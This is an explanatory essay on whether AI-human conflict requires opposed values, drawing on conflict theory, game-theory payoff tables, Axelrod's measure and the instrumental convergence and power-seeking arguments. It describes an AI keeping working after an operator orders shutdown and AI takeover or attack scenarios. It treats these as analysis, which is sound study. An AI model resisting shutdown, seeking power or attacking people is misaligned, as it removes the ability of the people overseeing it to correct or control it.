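# Does conflict between AI and humanity require conflicting values?

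## The claim that AI will come into conflict with humanity, and how to test it

Many people who warn of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe the danger as a conflict between AI and humanity. In 2023 a group of leading scientists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The size of the risk is disputed. The research leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, would put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively, according to MIRI's *The Problem*. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini found little consensus. Some theorists think catastrophe unlikely but worth taking seriously, and others doubt that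 it deserves even that much concern.

Pessimists and sceptics often both assume that conflict between AI and humanity would require opposed values. On this view, the AI wants one thing, people want another, and so the two become enemies. But an AI and people could want the same thing, and even if they wanted different things, they might not become enemies.

### The two-premise argument

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from a two-premise version of the claim: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes the milder case in which AI systems govern but people keep a good deal of freedom in their own lives.

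They then describe four main ways humanity might survive. The first premise would be false if scientific barriers stopped AI from becoming powerful enough, or if humanity banned the research. The second would be false if the goals of powerful AI systems kept them from destroying humanity (the authors call this "alignment"), or if people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones ("oversight").

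The claim that AI goals will conflict with human goals is the reason given for thinking the alignment route will fail. Humanity could survive an AI that was merely indifferent to it, such as one that cares only for abstruse mathematics or one that leaves to explore space. Cappelen and colleagues give four reasons, of unequal strength, to doubt that AI will meet even this low standard.

One reason is commercial. Companies want AI workers that promote the company's success, and companies already compete, often in contests where one firm's gain is another's loss. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to work against some humans, but a much weaker reason to expect a contest between AI and humanity, because each of those systems has humans on its side too. The argument from scarcity applies more broadly. Most goals take resources, AI needs computing hardware and energy, and people intend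 to stay in control of what they build, so even an AI indifferent to humans would have grounds to compete with them and resist their control. The other two reasons concern which goals AI systems will end up with. If an indifferent system left the Earth, its makers would go back to work on one they could exploit. And the main training method when the paper was written, in which human raters choose between pairs of outputs, gives little assurance that a system's goals will carry over to new situations.

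The estimated chance that AI destroys humanity depends heavily on this step. The authors calculate it by multiplying the chances that each of the four routes fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each chance is 50%, the result is 6.25%. If scientific barriers have a 10% chance of saving humanity, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%, the result is 21.6%. Raising only the alignment figure to 90% reduces the chance of destruction to about 4%, while lowering it to 10% increases the chance to about 39%. Nobody has measured any of these inputs, so the calculation is useful only for comparing sets of assumptions.

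The reasons also fall short of the premise, because they support a claim about goals and competition, while the premise is about destruction. Simon Goldstein, one of the three authors, makes this point himself in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, where he writes that the standard picture of AI risk has a blind spot: "most conflicts do not end in war".

### Four statements

Talk of AI–human conflict can mean any of the following:

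1. The AI's values differ from human values.
2. The AI's interests are opposed to human interests.
3. The two sides fight.
4. Humanity suffers a catastrophe.

None of these follows from the one before it without a further premise. Different values lead to opposed interests only if they make rival demands on something, such as land, energy or control. The mathematician AI has strange values, but if its work used no more than a desktop computer, its success would leave hardly anyone worse off. Opposed interests lead to fighting only if the parties fail to settle, and that failure needs explaining because fighting harms both of them. Employers and unions, for example, have opposed interests over wages but sign a contract most years.

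The last step seems the least doubtful, but it still needs an argument, because humanity might win, or lose and recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the path to catastrophe into stages (a hazardous process, real-world effects, spread, failure to intervene, failure to recover) and argues that evidence for one stage does not automatically support the others. It notes that financial collapse or regional war does not by itself imply human extinction, since people live all over the world and adapt in different ways.

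A later statement can also be true without the earlier ones being true. Two parties that would both be content with peace may fight because each fears the other. People may gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose the power to take them back, without any fighting. Refuting the claim that AI will have hostile values is therefore not enough to show that humanity is safe.

### Agents, values and interests

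In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions for the sake of outcomes. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity?* compares an AI's aims to those of a chess program, which makes choices, calculations and plans that tend towards checkmate. MIRI also uses the example of a chess engine, Stockfish, which never goes easy on an opponent and replans at once when someone blocks its attack. It needn't have feelings about winning to do this. Saying that an AI "wants" something is shorthand for saying that it persistently steers towards a result and works around obstacles.

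People disagree about whether AI systems have goals even in this thin sense. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected judgements from 272 experts, lists "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" as a risk category. One participant objected that any harm would come from human values imprinted on the model, because the AI has no goals of its own. Another replied, in effect, that a system that does damage while working through a checklist it wrote for itself is pursuing a goal, whether or not it has an inner life. The second view is enough for the analysis of conflict, which depends on how a system responds to what others do. But some designs might not have goals even in this sense. Bales and colleagues report that the engineer Eric Drexler thinks people can and should build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense. Such a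 system could still cause harm, but it would not be a party to a conflict.

A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. Bales and colleagues imagine an AI that wants only to prove theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or rent computers that search for proofs, so money is an instrumental goal for it and proofs are its final value. Two agents may therefore want the same money even if their final values have nothing in common.

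An agent's interests depend on how well the outcomes open to it would serve its final values, so they depend on its circumstances as well as its values. If computing power became free, the theorem-prover would lose its interest in money, even though its final value had not changed. Two parties have opposed interests when, among at least some of the possible outcomes, what is better for one is worse for the other.

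Alignment is the degree to which an AI system wants what the humans concerned want, or gives weight to their welfare. The word is also used more loosely. For example, an AI that explores space and gives no weight to human welfare would still count as a success on the alignment route of Cappelen and colleagues.

### How to read a payoff table

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, can represent each side's interests as numbers. In the tables below, the human side picks a row and the AI picks a column. Each cell lists the human side's payoff first and the AI's second, with higher numbers for outcomes that side likes better. Treating each side as a single player is a simplification.

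The first table shows a game of common interest. A person and an AI system run a power station together, and each must follow emergency plan A or plan B. Plan A works better, but it matters most that both follow the same plan.

| | AI follows A | AI follows B |
|---|---|---|
| **Human follows A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Human follows B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a cell from which neither party can do better by changing only its own choice. There are two here. If both follow A, neither gains by switching alone, and if both follow B, whoever switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other outcome would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Only the cell where both follow A is Pareto-efficient, since moving together from B to A would help both.

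So parties whose interests agree completely can still get stuck in a poor result. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey of research on AI agents, similarly argues that even if a group of agents share aligned values, the structure of their interaction can keep the whole system from an aligned outcome.

The second table is a mixed-motive game, in which interests are partly shared and partly opposed. It gives numerical values for a confrontation that *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes only in words such as "high" and "very low". AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with broadly human abilities. The human side can trust the AI or move first to disable it, and the AI can cooperate or fight.

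| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Human trusts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Human pre-empts** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both sides prefer trust and cooperation (3, 3) to open confrontation (1, 1), so their interests partly overlap. Their interests conflict in the top row, where the AI would gain by attacking a trusting human and the human would lose nearly everything. The AI does better by fighting whatever the human does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the human trusts and 1 instead of 0 if the human pre-empts. The human can work this out and therefore pre-empts, because 1 is better than 0. Confrontation is the only equilibrium, and it is not Pareto-efficient.

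The paper reaches the same conclusion whenever the AI expects more from a successful takeover than from peace. This requires the AI to do better by resisting a pre-emptive strike than by submitting, which the qualitative payoffs leave open. If resisting were worse, the AI would submit to a human who struck first. But the human would rather trust an AI that submits, the AI would attack a human who trusts it, and the human would rather strike first against an AI that attacks, so no cell of the payoff table would be stable.

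Opposed interests alone do not determine whether the two sides come into conflict. Suppose the AI's payoff from attacking a trusting human is 2 instead of 4, perhaps because takeover is risky or wrecks things the AI could use. Trust and cooperation then form an equilibrium. Confrontation remains one too, because a human who expects an attack still does best to strike first, and an AI that expects the strike still does best to resist. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each side believes about the other.

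In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose two sides are dividing a fixed stock of computer chips. Each can grab or hold back, and the payoffs are the chips won or lost, in thousands.

| | AI holds back | AI grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Human holds back** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Human grabs** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In equilibrium, both sides grab. Every cell is Pareto-efficient, because no move between cells can help one side without hurting the other, so there is nothing to negotiate. Popular pictures of humans against machines tend to assume a game like this. But fighting nearly always destroys something, and a small loss is enough to make the game a mixed-motive one. If the scramble destroys some of the chips, so that the cell where both grab becomes −0.5, −0.5, both sides would prefer that both held back. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes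 mixed motives as the normal case in strategic interactions, and predicts that even moderately aligned AI agents will show the mix of cooperation and competition familiar from human societies.

The tables show the parties' interests but not their values. The power-station game, for example, doesn't show whether the AI cares about the station's customers or about its own count of the emergencies it has handled. Anyone who argues that an AI's alien values would lead to war has to explain which table would describe the two parties' situation, and why.

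### The positions and the checks

Writers on AI risk fill in the missing premises differently. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom see the danger in indifference. In an argument that Caplan (2016) reprinted and answered, Yudkowsky says an AI need not hate people to hurt them, because leaving them alive would mean giving up other things it could do. Goldstein expects strategic war between parties of roughly comparable power, each with its own goals and able to reason about the other. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig emphasizes mutual fear, and warns that trying to control a superintelligent AI could cause the catastrophe that control is meant to prevent. Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, thinks AIs and humans with quite different values could trade and live under common laws.

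These positions disagree about different steps, so no single test will decide among them. A reader who meets the claim that AI will come into conflict with humanity can put these questions to it, in this order:

1. What does the speaker mean by "conflict"?
2. Would the two sides have opposed interests, or only different values?
3. If their interests are opposed, why would they fight instead of reaching a settlement?
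4. Could fear or a mistaken belief start a fight that neither side's interests call for?
5. What changes if one side is far stronger than the other?
6. Could humanity lose without any conflict at all?
7. What have experiments and real incidents with AI systems shown about any of these steps?

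## What counts as a conflict

Scholars have defined "conflict" in many ways, and the definitions differ on cases that matter for AI. In *Understanding Conflict*, Bartos and Wehr find this variety reasonable because scholars tend to define conflict according to their theories. A psychologist may define it by the adversaries' inner states, and a sociologist by observable behaviour. In Bartos and Wehr's own theory, a conflict can begin with incompatible goals, hostility, or both.

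### Six definitions

The economist Kenneth Boulding, in *Conflict and Defense* (1962), defined conflict as competition in which each party wants a position that clashes with what the other wants, and both know that they cannot both get their way. A position is a party's state, described by variables that can be ordered, as higher or lower or earlier or later, even if they cannot be measured. By this definition, two governments that each want sole control of an island are in conflict as soon as both know that their plans clash, even if neither has sent a ship.

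The sociologist Lewis Coser defined conflict more narrowly. *Introduction* (van der Dennen, 1990) quotes his 1956 definition of social conflict as a struggle over values and over claims to scarce status, power and resources, in which the opponents aim to "neutralize, injure or eliminate their rivals". Each side must therefore be acting against the other as well as trying to win what they are struggling over. Two shops that cut prices to win the same customers would not qualify unless one of them also set out to ruin the other. Coser includes values only as one of the things people struggle over.

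The social psychologist Morton Deutsch (1973) wrote that a conflict exists whenever activities are incompatible, meaning that one gets in the way of another. His definition requires neither awareness nor hostile aims, and it covers clashes between parties that want exactly the same thing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) gives an example, though the paper does not call it a conflict. Researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Although both models had the goal of letting the ambulance through, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Models without this special training failed in 2 of 40.

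The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung defined conflict as "actors in pursuit of incompatible goals" in *Theories of conflict*, a book he wrote mainly in the early 1970s. More precisely, he held that a conflict exists when no possible outcome is acceptable to every actor. It ends when some outcome becomes both possible and acceptable to all of them, which can happen because the actors find new resources or lower their demands, but also because one of them kills another.

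Galtung distinguishes this incompatibility, or contradiction, from attitude (what the actors think and feel) and behaviour (what they do). The three form a triangle, and van der Dennen reports that Galtung thought a conflict could start in any corner of it. People can have incompatible goals without hating each other or doing anything about it, and Galtung denies that the attitude has to be hostile.

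Galtung also separates conflicts of interest from conflicts of values, but his terms can mislead. A conflict of interest, for him, is one that an analyst finds in the structure of a relationship, such as exploitation, whether or not the people in it have noticed. A conflict of values is a clash between goals that the parties consciously pursue. Two princes who both want to own Milan would have a conflict of values in his sense, although they value the same city. It is clearer to say that they have opposed interests.

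Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome of a mixed-motive game that is not Pareto-efficient. This includes wars, lawsuits, overuse of a shared natural resource, and a race between governments to weaken their laws. They acknowledge that other writers often use the word more narrowly. Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" for a failure between parties with identical preferences, like the one between the two drivers. Teammates who win or lose together have identical preferences in this sense, provided they don't care who scores, but parties who want the same prize do not if only one of them can win it.

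Oddly, their definition would count a peace treaty that wasted some of the disputed land as a conflict, but not a duel over an indivisible prize between players who cared only about the prize. The duel is a zero-sum game, so every outcome is Pareto-efficient.

Goldstein defines war, rather than conflict in general, as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict that the parties fight to achieve some goal. A single drone strike would not be a war, because it is not sustained. The AI side need not have a government or an army. It could be a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical copies, a corporation of AI systems, or scattered systems that fight like guerrillas inside an existing country.

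These definitions have different requirements:

| Definition | Opposed final values? | Opposed interests? | Awareness? | Violence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulding | No | No, incompatible wishes are enough | Yes | No |
| Coser | No | Yes, rival claims to something | Yes | No, but a hostile aim |
| Deutsch | No | No | No | No |
| Galtung | No | Incompatible goals, which may be only means to an end | No | No |
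| Hammond and colleagues | No | Yes, in part | No | No |
| Goldstein (war) | No | Not by definition, though he assumes it for AI | Yes, in practice | Yes |

None of these definitions requires the parties to have opposed final values. McEnery (1985), cited in van der Dennen's survey, comes closer, defining conflict as the interaction of any two or more value systems and calling it malignant if it tends towards destruction and benign if it tends towards creative progress. In this sense, an AI with its own values would be in conflict with humanity as soon as the two interacted. But that would be true by definition, and it would give no reason to expect harm.

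### "Conflict theory" and game theory

"Conflict theory" usually refers to a tradition in sociology that goes back to Karl Marx and Max Weber. Ralf Dahrendorf, who revived it in the 1950s, preferred a picture of society as constantly changed by conflict to one in which shared norms hold it together in a rough equilibrium. Van der Dennen reproduces a summary of the view, according to which conflicts of interest are endemic, power is unequal, and social order rests on rules that powerful people issue and enforce. Coser writes in *Sociological Theory* that every social structure gives people occasions to make rival claims, and that some structures tolerate open disagreement better than others.

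In this tradition, a society can be full of conflict without any visible unrest. Game theorists instead specify the players, their choices and their payoffs, and then ask what the players will do. In their work, "conflict" can describe payoffs in which one player's gain is another's loss, or a result that leaves the players worse off than they needed to be. Galtung thought that his own theory and game theory were largely translatable into each other. He tracked how far each actor had got towards each goal, while game theorists concentrate on choices of action and usually reduce all of a player's goals to a single scale of utility.

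The difference matters when people apply these ideas to AI. Suppose AI systems have interests of their own and obey their operators only because the operators can delete them. A sociologist in Dahrendorf's tradition could say that the two groups are already in conflict, even if they remain at peace for a century. A game theorist might describe the same situation as a stable equilibrium and ask whether another arrangement would be better for both sides.

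### Axelrod's measure of conflict of interest

Interests can be more or less opposed. In *Conflict of Interest* (1970), the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a way to measure how much. *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria* (Hausken, 2007) quotes his definition: "the proportion of the joint demand area which is infeasible".

Axelrod's measure uses a graph with one party's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. One point on the graph, the disagreement point, shows what each party gets if they fail to agree. A second point shows the best payoff each could get from any agreement. The rectangle with these points at opposite corners contains all the joint demands the parties could make. The measure is the share of the rectangle's area that no agreement can reach.

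Suppose a company and an AI system are dividing a stock of computing power. Each gets 0 if talks fail and 1 if it receives the whole stock, so the rectangle is a square with an area of 1. The AI system receives a share *s* and the company receives the rest, 1 − *s*.

If every unit of computing power is worth as much as the last, the payoffs are *x* = *s* and *y* = 1 − *s*. The possible agreements lie on the line *x* + *y* = 1, and the reachable region below it is a triangle of area 0.5. The measure is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

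Now suppose each party values the first units more than later ones, so its payoff is the square root of its share. Then *x*² + *y*² = *s* + (1 − *s*) = 1, so the payoffs lie on a quarter-circle. The reachable area is π/4, or about 0.79, and the measure falls to about 0.21. An even split now gives each party 71% of the payoff it would get from the whole stock, instead of 50%.

The measure can also go above 0.5. If half the stock is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, perhaps because the project needs nearly all the machines at once, the payoffs are the squares of the shares. The frontier then curves towards the disagreement point, the reachable area is only 1/6, and the measure is about 0.83. But the parties could toss a coin for the whole stock, which would give each an expected payoff of 0.5, and by varying the odds they could reach any point on the straight line. If they accept such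 lotteries, the measure never exceeds 0.5. It is 0 when both parties can have their best outcome together, as in a game of common interest.

The company and the AI system want the same computing power in all three cases, and they may want it for the same purpose. The cases differ in how much each side loses by sharing, so we can't infer differences in values from the number.

*Conflict Strength* (Majer, Schweinsberg and colleagues, 2022) introduces a related coefficient for negotiation experiments, which compares what a negotiator could gain by competing with what she could gain by cooperating. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, as on the straight line above, the most she can win is exactly twice what she gets from an even compromise. On the quarter-circle, it is only about 1.4 times as much. The coefficient applies to two parties with mirror-image incentives, which humans and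 AI systems may not have.

Axelrod expected that, other things being equal, more conflict of interest, as measured by his number, would make "conflictful behavior" more probable. Hausken uses games with two possible agreements to argue that this need not follow.

On Axelrod's measure, there is less conflict when the result of failing to agree is worse. In one of his examples, agreement A gives the parties payoffs of 4 and 3, agreement B gives them 3 and 4, and they get 1 and 2 if neither gives way. The rectangle of joint demands is 3 by 2, so its area is 6. The only part that neither agreement can satisfy is a corner of area 1, so the measure is 1/6. If each party instead got 0 when neither gave way, the rectangle would grow to 4 by 4 while the corner stayed the same, and the measure would fall to 1/16.

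Hausken thinks a more harmful breakdown should mean more conflict. If a breakdown would do you no harm, I know you will hold out, so I give in and we don't clash. If it would harm you greatly, I expect you to give in, so I hold out for the agreement I prefer. You may reason about me in the same way, and then we both hold out. In the case of AI, the prospect of a devastating war could therefore lower the measured conflict of interest while encouraging each side to gamble that the other will back down. Whether they gamble depends on how they reason about each other, but Axelrod's measure describes only how far their interests are opposed.

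### Four cases

Four cases show where the definitions come apart.

A builder paves over an anthill without noticing it. We assume for the sake of argument that the ants have an interest in keeping their nest.

*The mistaken shutdown.* An AI system is backing up a hospital's records. The operator also wants the backup finished. But a false alarm leads her to think the system is deleting files, so she orders it to shut down. The system has evidence that the alarm is false and keeps working until she cuts the power.

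*The contract.* A company and an AI system reserve the same hours on the same computers, and each at first insists on having all the hours. After arguing for a week, they sign a contract that divides the hours between them.

*The armed attack.* AI-controlled drones attack a military base to seize the power station beside it, and the soldiers fight back.

| Definition | Anthill | Mistaken shutdown | Contract | Armed attack |
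|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulding | No, nobody is aware | Yes | Yes, until they sign | Yes |
| Coser | No, there is no struggle | No, there are no rival claims | No, neither aims to harm the other | Yes |
| Deutsch | Yes | Yes | Yes, until they sign | Yes |
| Galtung | Arguably, as an unnoticed conflict of interest | Only in their immediate goals | Yes, until they sign | Yes |
| Hammond and colleagues | Only if sparing the nest would have cost nothing | No, it is miscoordination | No, unless the deal or the dispute wasted something | Yes, if a settlement would have suited both better |
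| Goldstein (war) | No | No | No | Only if it grows large and lasts |

Whether the destruction of the anthill was a conflict depends on which alternatives Hammond and colleagues' definition counts as available. If the builder could have moved the road a metre without giving anything up, the ants would have been better off and the builder no worse off, so the outcome was not efficient. If moving the road would have meant giving up even a little, the outcome was efficient, and the destruction of the nest was not a conflict in their sense. Similarly, an AI's destruction of humanity would not be a conflict by this definition if the AI lost nothing by it and could not have spared anyone without giving something up.

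In the mistaken shutdown, the two parties have the same final goal and would have made the same choice with the same information. They are still in conflict under Boulding's definition, which requires only incompatible wishes, because "on" and "off" are incompatible. In the contract case, by contrast, the parties' interests are opposed over each hour of computer time, but nobody gets hurt.

The armed attack can count as a conflict under all the definitions, although two attach conditions. Most readers probably picture this case when they hear that AI and humanity will come into conflict, and it requires far more evidence than the other three cases.

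### How the meaning shifts in an argument

The best definition depends on the question. Someone estimating how many people might die needs Goldstein's definition of war, or something close to it. A negotiator who wants to know whether there is anything to bargain over, and how far apart the parties are, can use Axelrod's measure. Boulding's definition suits the study of threats and deterrence, which work only on parties that know they have a rival. Galtung's is more useful for finding trouble before the parties have noticed it. Deutsch's definition, based on incompatible activities, is useful to engineers who run many AI agents on the same network, because agents can block one another even when they all work for the same person. Hammond and colleagues' definition suits a regulator who wants to know whether everyone could have done better.

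Trouble starts when a writer uses one definition to support a claim and another to draw the conclusion. Consider this argument:

1. Advanced AI will have goals that differ from human goals, so AI and humanity will be in conflict.
2. Conflict between two powerful parties leads to large-scale destruction.
3. So AI and humanity will destroy one another, or one will destroy the other.

The argument equivocates, using "conflict" in a different sense in each step. The first step is plausible only if the word means something as weak as McEnery's meeting of value systems. Even incompatible goals, in Galtung's sense, would need a further argument. The second step is plausible only if the word means war. If it means "incompatible goals" throughout, the second step is false, because most parties with incompatible goals settle or put up with each other. If it means "war" throughout, the second step is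 nearly true by definition, but the first is true only if different goals are enough to start a war, which nobody has shown.

Goldstein also uses "conflict" for both clashing goals and violence, but without confusing the two. He assumes that AI systems have goals that conflict with human ones, then asks separately "whether this conflict is likely to become violent", and uses a bargaining model of war to answer that question.

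A defender of the argument might reply that conflicts of goals tend to turn violent. Van der Dennen says they do, and he quotes a 1965 paper in which Galtung repeated the proposition that conflict behaviour tends to become destructive because frustration leads to aggression. In his later book, Galtung called it biased to assume from the start that conflict leads to frustration and frustration to aggression. Even if frustration does tend to make human conflicts violent, whether AI systems have the same tendency is an empirical question, which the definition of "conflict" cannot settle.

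The meaning of "conflict" can also shift when research is summarized. If a study uses Hammond and colleagues' definition of conflict and reports a high rate of it among AI agents, the agents may only have overfished a simulated lake. A headline writer could easily present that result as evidence that AI agents are violent.

Sceptics can make a similar mistake in the other direction by arguing that AI systems will not hate people, so there will be no conflict, so people have nothing to fear. Here "conflict" means hostility, but the conclusion is about harm, and the builder harmed the ants without being hostile to them. Both kinds of argument are easier to check if the speaker replaces "conflict" with what they mean by it: different values, opposed interests, hostility, fighting or harm.

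## Whether different values mean opposed interests

Many arguments that AI and humanity will conflict start from the inference that different values mean opposed interests. This inference is unreliable, because parties who want different things can often both have them. Parties can also be rivals because they want the same thing. People who defend the inference usually add the premise that almost any final value gives an agent reason to gather resources and stay switched on. If so, an AI's instrumental goals will clash with ours whatever it ultimately wants.

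### Wanting the same thing

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant repeats a joke about Francis I of France and the emperor Charles V, whose armies fought over Milan in the 1520s. In the joke, Francis promises to want whatever Charles wants, and both want Milan. Kant was answering philosophers who thought the desire for happiness could be the basis of a law for everyone because everyone has it. But each person wants his own happiness, so a desire that all people share can set them against one another.

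In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that if two men desire the same thing and cannot both enjoy it, they become enemies. The men need not have different values. Hobbes starts from how alike people are, because people of roughly equal ability have roughly equal hopes of getting what they want. But wanting the same thing does not make people enemies in this way if they can both enjoy it, as when two people want to watch the same sunset.

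If Francis and Charles both say "I want Milan", Francis wants Francis to rule the city and Charles wants Charles to rule it. A value is self-regarding if it refers to whoever holds it ("that I have it"), and impartial if it does not ("that it exist", no matter who has it). Suppose Charles would govern Milan better than Francis. The numbers below show how much each man values each outcome, first if each wants to rule the city himself, and then if both only want somebody to govern it well.

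| Who rules Milan | Francis, self-regarding | Charles, self-regarding | Both men, impartial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francis | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Charles | 0 | 1 | 8 |

The men rank the outcomes in opposite orders if their values are self-regarding, but in the same order if they share the impartial value, in which case Francis would hand the city over. A shortage of cities could not then make their interests opposed, because they would agree about how to rank every pair of outcomes. They might still quarrel if Francis believed he was the better governor, much as the operator and the AI system clashed over the hospital backup, but that would be a disagreement about facts.

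Values must be both impartial and shared to rule out conflict. If one person wants every house in a town painted red and another wants every house painted blue, both have impartial values, since neither cares who owns the houses or who paints them. They are still opposed over every house because they don't share a value.

"Giving AI human values" is an ambiguous aim. An AI that had learned from people to want survival, wealth and independence for itself would have human values, but it would compete with them. Favouring somebody else can also lead an AI to compete. If two rival firms each tell a copy of the same AI system to win a contract for its employer, the copies have opposed interests even though their instructions match. But Svarc points out in *Defending Alignment* that nation-states also favour some people over others, and that this on its own gives little reason to expect them to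 destroy humanity.

### Wanting different things

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could get all they want, since everything could be a red cube. But Grace says the two are probably at odds if each project might fail for lack of energy.

Suppose one person wants objects to be red and another wants them to be cubes. There are 100 objects, none of them red or cubic, and painting or shaping an object takes one unit of energy. With 200 units, the two people can turn every object into a red cube. With 100 units, they can do only 100 of the 200 jobs, so each object they paint means one fewer they can shape. With 150 units, each person can count on 50 because the other can use at most 100, and they compete for the remaining 50.

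Now suppose their wants have limits. One would be content with 40 red objects and the other with 50 cubes. Together they need 90 units, so 100 units are enough for both.

The table also shows Axelrod's measure of conflict of interest, which is the share of the parties' joint demands that no agreement can meet. Each person's payoff is the number of objects that are as he wants them, up to a limit if there is one. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

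| Energy available | What the two want | Units they compete for | Axelrod's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 red, 100 cubes | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 100 red, 100 cubes | 50 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 100 red, 100 cubes | 100 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 40 red, 50 cubes | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 40 red, 50 cubes | 10 | 0.025 |

The pair's values don't change across the first three rows, but the pair go from having no opposed interests to competing for every unit. Their values alone therefore aren't enough to tell which of these rows they are in.

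If some people want houses to be red and others want them to be blue, more energy would not help, because houses are what is scarce and each can be only one colour at a time. But limits on what they want would still help. If one group wants only 40 red houses and the other wants only 50 blue ones, a town of 100 houses can satisfy both.

Many differences in values within human societies involve little opposition. Grace argues that people's values would probably differ somewhat even after long reflection, so "human values" covers a region rather than a single point. If an AI's values fell inside that region, a given person would not obviously be worse off under its influence than under the influence of other people. She also describes a wider region of values that are compatible with acceptable behavior under the right incentives. Even very bad people usually do nothing too objectionable, because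 they would not benefit from it. Grace expects this wider region to be smaller for more capable creatures such as advanced AI, which might have less to lose by misbehaving.

### The claim that almost every goal needs the same resources

One reply to Grace's example is that a sufficiently ambitious agent is always short of energy. Stephen Omohundro gave a general argument for this in 2008, drawing on microeconomic theory. He held that an efficient goal-directed system would tend to make itself more efficient, protect its main goal from change, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, whatever that goal was and even if nobody programmed these tendencies in. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) illustrates the argument with a computer whose only goal is to win at chess. It cannot win while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on during the game.

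Nick Bostrom gave the claim its usual form in 2012 and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. He wrote that some instrumental goals would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and final goals are largely independent. If both theses hold, a powerful AI could have almost any final values and still want the energy, materials and control that people want. Almost any human and almost any AI would then be in the position of Grace's pair with 100 units.

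In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith adds a second source of opposition. He argues that power helps capable, strategic agents pursue their objectives, so by default they have incentives to gain and keep it. If their objectives are bad, people will not want them to succeed, which makes the agents and those people adversaries. The agents then have a reason to seek power over humans in particular, even if they have enough of everything else.

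In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues (2019) tried to give part of the argument a mathematical basis. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In their model, an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each, and its goals are the rewards it attaches to the states.

In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, where it can stay in any one of them. The agent is patient, so only its final state matters much to it. We know nothing about its goals, so each of the four final states is equally likely to be its favourite. In three cases out of four, the favourite is a room, and the agent avoids shutdown to get there.

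Their measure of the power that an agent has in a state *s* is

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and V\*(*s*) is the most total reward the agent can collect from then on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later, and E is the average over all the goals the agent might have. The formula subtracts the current reward because power concerns the future. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5, the average of a single reward. The corridor has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three rewards.

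The general theorem covers any two actions where the futures available after one include a copy, with the states relabelled, of the futures available after the other. At least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour the action with more futures as favour the other. In most formal problems, shutdown leads to only one future, so agents with most goals will avoid it. Turner and colleagues also suggest, in a passage quoted in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents around them. This claim is the one that would establish opposed interests, but they offer it as a conjecture.

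### Why useful power need not mean destructive power

Critics of the argument mostly accept that resources and survival are useful for many goals, but they deny that we can infer much from this about what an AI would do to get them.

*Instrumental Divergence* separates the claim that power or resources would be valuable to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow, the paper's author, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and because he might fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and develop advanced technology on the way, because that would delay the milk. Some people reply that a superintelligence would have to give up little to acquire such things. Gallow answers that what counts as giving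 something up depends on what the agent wants. The reply therefore assumes something about the AI's desires, but the argument that an AI would seek power was supposed to work even when its desires are unknown.

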